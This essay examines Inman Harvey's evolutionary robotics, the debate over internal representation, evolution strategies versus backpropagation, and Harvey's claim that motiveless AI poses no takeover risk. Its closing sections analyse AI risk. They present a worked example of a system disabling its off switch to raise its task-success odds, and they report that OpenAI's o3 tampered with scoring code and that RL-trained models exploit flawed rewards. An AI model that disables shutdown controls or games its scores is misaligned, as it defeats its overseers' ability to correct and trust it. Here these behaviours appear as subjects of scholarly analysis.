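Harvey knew of this work. The first page of Marstaller and colleagues' paper in *Neural Computation* (2013) carries the line "Communicated by Inman Harvey", though that does not mean he agreed with it. He would probably answer that R measures only a correlation between the network and the world, and has no term for the user and audience that he thought a representation needs. The title of a lecture he gave in 2011 ended "we don't really have little men inside our heads", according to Robohub's *ShanghAI Lectures* (2014).

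The one-bit example supports part of his complaint. The memory unit scores one bit even if it has no outgoing connections. In that case it carries information about the block but doesn't affect what the agent does, and it would be odd to say that the agent represents the block's direction. R therefore cannot be a complete definition of representation.

But its defenders can repair it without adding a homunculus to the network. They can flip the unit from 1 to 0 while the block is out of sight and see where the agent goes. If it heads for the place where a block moving the other way would have landed, the rest of the network is using the unit as a guide to direction. Marstaller and colleagues already described a similar method, forcing units to 0 or 1 to find those with no effect on fitness. In Harvey's terms, such a result would provide a symbol, a user and a thing referred to, lacking only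 an audience, which a memory does not seem to need.

Harvey could still describe the same result as a change in one variable that puts the whole system on a different path. Both descriptions predict the same movement, so the argument is largely about a word, much as Harvey suggested in 2008. *Misrepresentations* called for "linguistic hygiene", but also held that interesting real problems would remain afterwards and that artificial life was well suited to tackling them.

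One such problem is how much of an agent's success comes from its internal states and how much from its body and surroundings. In *Friends Reunited?*, Michael Wheeler wrote that evolutionary robotics was no longer the "bitter enemy" of representation that it had seemed in the 1990s, but he thought it still posed two difficulties. The body and the world may supply the flexibility usually credited to representations, and the parts of a system may influence one another so continuously that nobody can say what each contributes. Experiments can address both. Another question is whether an agent can use its internal states to consider something that has not happened. R does not measure this, because Marstaller and colleagues excluded information about imagined worlds from it. Their experiment is good evidence that evolution can produce useful memories, but not that it can produce the imagination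 and planning that Clark and Toribio had in mind.

### Criticism from sympathisers

Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers who use the same methods. Di Paolo, Tom Froese and others had evolved pairs of agents that could tell a live partner from an inanimate object. They argued that this ability lay in the interaction itself, which is more stable with a live partner, and needed no partner-detecting module in either agent. In 2020 Sangati and Hofmann, in *The Role of Co-Representations in Joint Tracking*, called these studies interesting and important but said that nobody had properly examined whether the agents' internal states represented anything. They also said the tasks were too easy to challenge psychologists who believe in representations, since those psychologists already accept that people can synchronise with one another without them.

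Sangati and Hofmann chose a harder task from experimental psychology. Two agents steer a tracker that has to stay on top of a moving target. One agent can push the tracker only to the left and the other only to the right. The target reverses at each end of a line, so a good pair has to start slowing the tracker before the target turns. Psychologists had attributed human success at this task to each person learning to predict what the other will do.

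Each simulated agent had a CTRNN of eight neurons. The best pair that shared the work scored 0.966 out of 1, and averaged 0.955 when the researchers changed the speeds, starting points, borders and number of turns. This pair slowed down in advance at the right-hand border but not at the left. Even after the researchers allowed for the positions of the target and tracker, activity in each agent's network helped to predict the other agent's next movement just before the target reached a border, but not in the middle of the line. This is roughly what one would expect if each agent represented its partner's coming action when it mattered.

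A further test makes that reading doubtful. When Sangati and Hofmann replaced one partner with a recording of its earlier movements, the pair did almost exactly as well. The agents had apparently evolved to rely on a predictable partner rather than to respond to a live one. They also set the tracker's speed directly, whereas the human task used separate button presses, which was one reason for thinking it needed representation. The researchers could not reliably evolve agents that worked with buttons. Sangati and Hofmann looked inside the agents, as they had said such studies should, but only partly provided the harder task they had called for. They left open whether the patterns they found were representations.

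### False beliefs, language and the world as a source of information

Harvey also approached the problem through philosophy. In 2003 he and Di Paolo published *Decisions and noise*, a short paper on what can be studied by evolving agents and analysing them as dynamical systems. In 2019 Harvey took up one of the best-known tests of higher cognition in *Neurath's boat and the Sally-Anne test*. In the test, a child watches Sally put a marble in a basket and leave the room. Anne then moves the marble to a box, and the child is asked where Sally will look for it when she comes back. To answer correctly, the child has to keep track of where Sally thinks the marble is, even though it is no longer there.

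Sally's belief gives off no signal and is about a situation that no longer exists, so the test is representation-hungry in two ways. Harvey's general position suggests the reply that people say Sally has a false belief in order to describe and predict her as a whole person, which does not imply that part of her brain contains a picture of the marble in the basket. That may be right about the word "belief". But the child still answers correctly, so something in the child must differ depending on whether Sally saw the marble move. None of the evolved agents described here does anything comparable.

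The most ambitious attempt from Harvey's side to reach higher cognition concerns language. In *Linguistic Bodies* (2018), Di Paolo, Elena Cuffari and Hanne De Jaegher extended the idea of participatory sense-making to language, which they treated as a shared activity before it is anything in an individual's head. They traced a series of increasingly complex ways of interacting, each resolving tensions created by the one before, that ends with people who can talk, including to themselves.

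This fits well with Harvey's account of representation, since spoken words have users, audiences and things they refer to, and opponents of internal representation accept public representations of this kind. It also fits his belief that only humans with language reason explicitly. Someone planning tomorrow's breakfast could do it by talking, aloud or silently, and the words would stand in for the absent coffee. The macaques are the obvious difficulty, because they have no language yet act on grooming they saw some time ago. Silent thought is another, because whatever replaces the spoken word is inside the head. *Linguistic Bodies* is a philosophical account with no experiment comparable to the counting agents. Facchin, who shares its rejection of internal representations, concedes that it and similar attempts have not convinced those who accept them.

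Facchin proposes rejecting the challenge instead of meeting it. The challenge rests on the assumption that the environment generally lacks the information needed for thinking about absent or abstract things, so the agent has to supply it from within. Facchin argues that this is false, and that people usually think in surroundings that provide the information they need. A shopper buying coffee for tomorrow, for instance, might have a list, a familiar shop and labelled shelves.

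The argument is a useful warning against imagining thinkers with nothing around them. But Clark and Toribio need only some cases in which the information is missing, because their target was the claim that cognition never involves representation. The experiments above include such cases by design. Once Izquierdo had removed the food, nothing on the line indicated which landmark the food had been at, so the agent had to bring that information with it. Facchin also argues that believers in representation must, by their own assumptions, accept that their opponents have already met the challenge. Even if that is correct, it concerns only what one side is entitled to demand, and the macaques' memory and the child's answer still need explaining.

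## Deep learning's success and Harvey's answer, 2012 to 2026

The agents that found the fifth landmark in Izquierdo's 2024 experiment had five or six neurons. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin with a network that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. It had 60 million parameters (adjustable numbers, mainly the strengths of its connections). Their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, helped to persuade much of the field to take up deep learning, which trains many-layered networks by backpropagation. The founders of evolutionary robotics also disliked hand-written rules, but their field never produced anything on that scale.

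### Trial time and the reality gap

One reason is how long the trials take. Testing 30 controllers for one minute each over 100 generations would take a single robot 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours, not counting breakdowns. The Sussex robot that approached a triangle took an hour and a half per generation, three times as long. Harder tasks tend to need longer trials, more controllers and more generations, and the total time is the product of all three.

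Simulation is faster than testing on a real robot, but it introduces the reality gap. Jakobi, Husbands and Smith (1998) wrote in *Robot Space Exploration by Trial and Error* that even simple behaviours typically took thousands of trials. Controllers from a crude simulation might fail on the real robot, while a simulation detailed enough to prevent this might be no faster than reality.

Jakobi's remedy was the "minimal simulation". The experimenter first lists the few interactions between robot and world that the behaviour needs. For wall following, one might be that a sensor's reading rises as the robot nears a wall. The simulation models these interactions roughly and varies them a little from trial to trial, so that controllers learn to tolerate error. It varies everything else so much that a controller can succeed only by ignoring it. Deep learning researchers later used a very similar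 method, called domain randomisation, to train robots in simulation. But somebody still has to know in advance what the behaviour depends on, which is easier for following a wall than for cooking a meal.

Jakobi and colleagues also complained that their field had mostly produced one-off controllers for fairly simple behaviours, each suited to a particular robot. They wanted systematic studies of what evolution could find, and warned that "without them the field will die".

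The ImageNet network needed no trials of this kind. It was trained on photographs, which were already recordings of the real world, and a computer can process a photograph much faster than a robot can cross a room. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained it on 1.2 million photographs, going through the full set about 90 times in five or six days on two graphics cards.

### One score per trial, or an error for every connection

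The other reason is how much a network can learn from each attempt. Take a network with one input, x = 1, which passes through a connection of strength w₁ = 2 and then another of strength w₂ = 3. The output is y = w₁w₂x = 6. If the right answer is 5, a common measure of the error is E = ½(y − 5)², which is 0.5. Backpropagation starts at the output and works backwards to find how the error would change with each connection:

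∂E/∂y = y − 5 = 1

∂E/∂w₂ = 1 × w₁x = 2

∂E/∂w₁ = 1 × w₂x = 3

Both connections are too strong, and a small change to the first has a larger effect. Subtracting a hundredth of each result gives w₁ = 1.97 and w₂ = 2.98, and the output falls to about 5.87. In a larger network the method reuses the results from later layers to calculate those for earlier ones, so a single backward pass gives the results for every connection.

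An evolutionary algorithm would receive only this network's error, 0.5, and would have to try changes to find out which way to adjust each connection. Evolution changes many parameters at once, which is faster than testing all 60 million one at a time, a process that would take about 114 years at a minute each. But a single score doesn't show which of the changes helped, so sorting good changes from bad still takes many trials.

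Backpropagation needs an unbroken chain of formulas from each connection to the error. A robot's physical interactions, such as a wheel slipping on the floor or light reflecting off a surface, do not supply one. No one at Sussex had a list of the correct motor commands for each moment of a robot's journey either. Evolution was a sensible choice for their problem, but much of what people wanted from AI turned out to be a different problem, for which there were plenty of recorded examples.

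### Evolution strategies and large language models

Evolution has since made a partial return. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used it to adjust every parameter of language models with up to 8 billion of them. An evolution strategy makes N copies of a model and adds different random noise to each. It scores the copies and then moves the original towards the noise that did well:

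θ ← θ + α · (1/N) Σₙ Rₙ εₙ

θ stands for all the model's parameters, εₙ is the noise for copy n, Rₙ is that copy's score compared with the average, and α sets the step size. A copy that scores below average has a negative Rₙ, so its term moves the parameters in the direction opposite to its noise.

The task was Countdown, in which the model must reach a target number by doing arithmetic on given numbers. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The researchers compared their method with two standard forms of reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for its answers. The table gives the percentage of problems that five of the seven models solved with the researchers' method and with the better form of reinforcement learning for each model.

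| Model | Before tuning | Reinforcement learning | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The comparison if anything favoured reinforcement learning, because Qiu and colleagues searched for good settings for each reinforcement learning run but used the same settings for every evolution run. They needed only 30 copies per generation, the same population size used to evolve the Sussex triangle robot.

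Such a small population worked on models that had already learned a great deal through backpropagation. The procedure resembles what Harvey recommended in SAGA, which was to adapt a population that can already do something, but it does not show that evolution could have produced the language model in the first place.

In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) tried that harder task. They reduced the memory and computation that the noise required, which allowed up to 1,048,576 copies per update, and trained a small recurrent language model from scratch. The model used only whole-number arithmetic, which makes ordinary backpropagation awkward. Its prediction error on new text was 3.40 bits per byte, against 3.58 for a more conventional network that they trained by backpropagation. Good large language models get below 1, so both models were weak, and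 they also differed in design.

Their mathematics also weakens the contrast between evolution and gradients. Sarkar and colleagues proved that with small enough noise, the update in a very large model approaches the gradient. So these methods may work at scale because they use many scores to estimate the gradient that backpropagation calculates in one backward pass.

Evolution strategies are still useful where no backward pass is available. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) applied one to a score that depends on two separate answers, one to a question and one about whether the model knows the answer. Standard training treats the two as unrelated examples. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) credits evolution strategies with another advantage, better coverage of possible solutions, measured by whether a model solves a mathematical problem at least once in several attempts.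 These are good reasons to keep evolution as a tool, though backpropagation remains the normal way to build the models it is applied to.

### Hinton and the school friend

Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, had known Harvey since they were seven. He told Husbands, for the University of Sussex obituary, that when they were teenagers Harvey suggested that a memory might be spread over many brain cells and that each cell might help to store many memories. Hinton said that idea "drove my research for the next 60 years".

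Hinton had told the story before Harvey died, so it was not just a kindness for an obituary. In GV's *Geoffrey Hinton on the Exploration of Thought* (2022), a podcast interview, he named Harvey as the friend who got him interested in neural networks in about 1966. Talking to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, he left the friend unnamed but explained the comparison with a hologram, in which every part of the plate holds some information about the whole picture. The idea was already in circulation when Harvey passed it on to Hinton, who would spend his career on it. The psychologist Karl Lashley had argued for something like it decades earlier. Harvey returned to the image in his keynote at the 2018 artificial life conference, *Artificial Life beyond AI: Neats, Scruffies and Holograms*. "Neats" and "scruffies" are old nicknames for AI researchers who wanted formal theories and those who were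 happy with whatever worked.

Hinton said in the obituary that when Harvey came back to AI in 1986, Harvey thought reinforcement learning "a better bet than backpropagation", and that they argued about it for 40 years. Like reinforcement learning, evolution can work from a score without anyone supplying the right answer. Hinton objected to this kind of learning because of scale, and in the 2022 interview he described Alan Turing's version as a "reinforcement view of learning that really doesn't scale very well".

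Current language models use both backpropagation and learning from rewards. Developers first train a model by backpropagation to predict the next piece of text. Then they reward it for good answers, using backpropagation again to adjust its connections so that such answers become more likely. Harvey could point out that imitation was not enough and that learning from rewards became a standard part of training. Hinton could reply that the rewards would be of little use without the first stage, or without gradients to act on them. Rewards provide a training signal and backpropagation distributes it through the network, so the success of systems that combine them cannot settle the argument.

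Another of Harvey's ideas, that a network can learn while its connections stay fixed, has done better than the argument with Hinton suggests. He and Izquierdo had evolved networks that did this. A language model does something similar when it learns a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. It was not evolved to do so, but it demonstrates the same principle on a much larger scale.

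### Capable machines and natural minds

The evidence is now heavily against the claim that evolved agents are the better route to capable AI. No evolved robot controller has done anything comparable to what language models have done. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school pupils, which was enough for a gold-medal score. In March 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that the length of software tasks the best models could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with length measured by how long a task takes a skilled person.

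These models have no bodies, although they learned from text written by people who do. They are existence proofs of the kind Harvey liked, and they are evidence against the view that demanding intellectual work requires a body of one's own.

The second claim is that evolved agents better explain natural cognition. Deep learning's success weakens this claim much less because, as Harvey said of his own robots, the mechanism that produces an ability in a machine need not be the one that animals use. Bees, for example, do not learn to navigate by training on vast amounts of text. But the same caution applies to a CTRNN with seven neurons, and evolved agents' trouble with representation-hungry tasks remains a problem regardless of progress in deep learning. To support the second claim, researchers would have to show that evolved agents predict something about real animals that other models do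 not.

Interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of deep networks, bears more directly on Harvey's argument against careless talk of representation. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They could then read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they changed that activity to match a slightly different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the new board. This shows that later parts of the network use the activity as a guide to the board, which a correlation alone could not show.

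Harvey's account allows for the Othello result. His main objection was that an observer can usually divide a network into modules in many ways. In a network built in layers, however, one division is much more natural than the others. The result is therefore good evidence that some networks contain states worth calling representations, at least for those who don't think a representation needs an audience. It does not show that brains contain them, or that a small recurrent network in a robot does.

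In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Nelson Elhage and colleagues (2022) showed that very small networks can store more features of their input than they have neurons, by spreading each feature over several neurons and using each neuron for several features. This is close to what Harvey had suggested about memories in the schoolboy remark. Researchers still dispute how far large language models work this way.

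### Tools without motives

Harvey gave his fullest answer to deep learning in the journal article *Motivations for Artificial Intelligence, for Deep Learning, for ALife* (Harvey, 2024). He called deep learning's achievements "astonishing" and expected them to bring immense benefits as well as risks to society. His argument has three steps.

Harvey divided the technical approaches to AI into two camps. One includes GOFAI and other work that takes the computer as its model. The other descends from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of feedback and control in animals and machines, and includes artificial life. He put deep learning in the second camp. On this account, its success is a victory for his own side, broadly understood, over hand-written symbols.

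This is fair as history. Hinton told Mitchell that his supervisor in Edinburgh in the 1970s spent five years trying to talk him out of neural networks and into symbolic AI. But shared origins do not make deep learning a success for evolutionary robotics. Deep learning shares its preference for learning over programming, but did without its robots, evolution and minimal agents.

In the second step, Harvey found the same divide in how researchers frame AI problems, and regretted that nobody had recognised it. Even when they used cybernetic methods, researchers had overwhelmingly kept the older framing, in which people build tools for people to use, and the tools have no agency or motives of their own. Harvey had been working towards this point for some years, as in his 2020 conference paper *What Matters? Agent Concerns, Agent-designer Concerns*. Only the designers of the triangle robot had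 concerns; the robot had none.

The third step is about existential risk, here the fear of "robots taking over". If AI systems have no motives, they have no wish to take over. Harvey concluded that the risks "may be blamed exclusively on human users", because "the robots could not care less". He presented a shorter version, *AI, Mortality and Existential Risk*, at the 2024 artificial life conference. The word "mortality" in both titles recalls a view common in artificial life, and shared by Di Paolo's enactive approach, that things matter to an animal because it can die.

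The second step describes what people had built so far, which was already changing. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, defines agency as the capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents, and describes AI development as increasingly reliant on it. By that definition, software that carries out a day's work by itself has some agency, whether or not anything matters to it.

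### Harm without caring

A harder objection to the third step is that a system can do harm in pursuit of a goal without caring about anything, including its own survival. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AIs with very different goals would protect themselves and acquire resources, because both help achieve almost any goal. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini review this argument in *Artificial Intelligence* as the "Problem of Power-Seeking".

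Suppose, for example, that a system will finish its task with probability 0.9 if it keeps running, and there is a 20% chance that its operator will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, it succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If it disables the switch, it succeeds with probability 0.9. A system that picks the action most likely to succeed will therefore disable the switch, even though survival has no value in the calculation. This holds only if the system can plan that far ahead and reach the switch, and if nothing in its goal counts against disabling it.

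Harvey's robots are a milder example. They had no motives, but some spun in tight circles to score for distance, which their designer had not wanted. Qiu and colleagues reported that language models trained with reinforcement learning also tended to exploit flaws in their scores unless the researchers added a penalty, but that models trained with their own evolution strategy did so less. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's model o3 had sometimes tampered with the code that scored or timed its work instead of doing the task as intended.

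Some of Harvey's critics would accept nearly everything he said about motives. *Moral zombies* calls talk of AI "drives" figurative, since algorithms feel no pull towards anything. In reply to a similar argument, *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) says that an AI clearly does not need to care to have goals and carry them out. *Extinction of the human species* goes further and treats indifference as part of the danger, because a capable system might get round human oversight and change the environment with no concern for whether people survive.

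Hinton disagreed with Harvey about motives too. In *Living with Alien Beings*, a talk at MIT, he discussed the risk that AI will take over and disputed the idea that AI systems cannot have genuine desires. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, a summary of one of his talks, he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within 20 years at 20%, which is a personal judgement. The objection that AI systems could adopt harmful subgoals does not depend on that estimate or on whether the systems have genuine desires.

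Harvey's best reply is that the subgoals come from people. Jaeger (2023) argues this in detail in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*. An organism continually builds and repairs itself, so staying alive is a goal that nobody gave it. An algorithm's goals always come from outside, however indirectly, and it acts only on somebody's behalf. On this view, a system that disables its off switch is pursuing a goal that people chose, and can do so only because people left the switch within its reach.

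Harvey's reply is strong on blame. If we accept it, a company cannot excuse itself by saying that its AI decided to do something. Harvey blamed the user, though, and the person at fault may well be the developer. The reply is much weaker on danger. A dam has no motives, but engineers still have to find out how it might fail, and knowing whom to blame afterwards does not prevent a flood.

Harvey's philosophy also makes his reply harder to defend. He treated beliefs and desires as ways to describe and predict a whole agent. On that view, a system seems to want a high score if saying so is the best way to predict what it does. Harvey would need a further condition, most obviously mortality, to rule this out. But that would only restrict the word "motive" to living things, and would not make the system any less dangerous.

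### Hossaini and the danger of lifelike machines

In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Ali Hossaini (2025) of King's College London agrees with Harvey that current systems pursue only goals that people assign to them, and that real agency belongs to living things, which capture energy to maintain and reproduce themselves. But he thinks the likelier danger is that somebody will build machines with this kind of agency, deliberately or by accident. These machines would not need to be clever to be dangerous, just as bacteria kill people without any intelligence. A simple robot that could gather energy and make its own replacements might spread like zebra mussels or another invasive species.

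One of Hossaini's examples, a 1998 paper by Christian Scheier, Rolf Pfeifer and Yasuo Kuniyoshi, is close to Harvey's work. It describes a crude robot with a simple neural network that learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects, helped by its limited body and senses. Hossaini wrote that such research is obscure "and we should be thankful for this". Harvey's argument implies a similar warning, although he was making a different point. If we are safe from an AI revolt because nothing matters to AI, then artificial life researchers who want to build agents with something at stake would remove that protection if they succeeded.

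Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) describes a related paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They too wanted more evolutionary thinking in the debate about AI risk, which they thought focused too much on the moment when machines reach human-level intelligence.

Hossaini proposes engineering standards that would stop machines from taking energy directly from their surroundings, and audits of energy use to detect any that do. The standards would need careful drafting, since harmless machines such as solar-powered weather stations already take energy this way. Reproduction is the more important half of his definition, and no robot can yet make a copy of itself from raw materials. His measures would also miss the case that troubles Harvey's other critics, because a language model that disables its off switch can still run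 on ordinary mains electricity.
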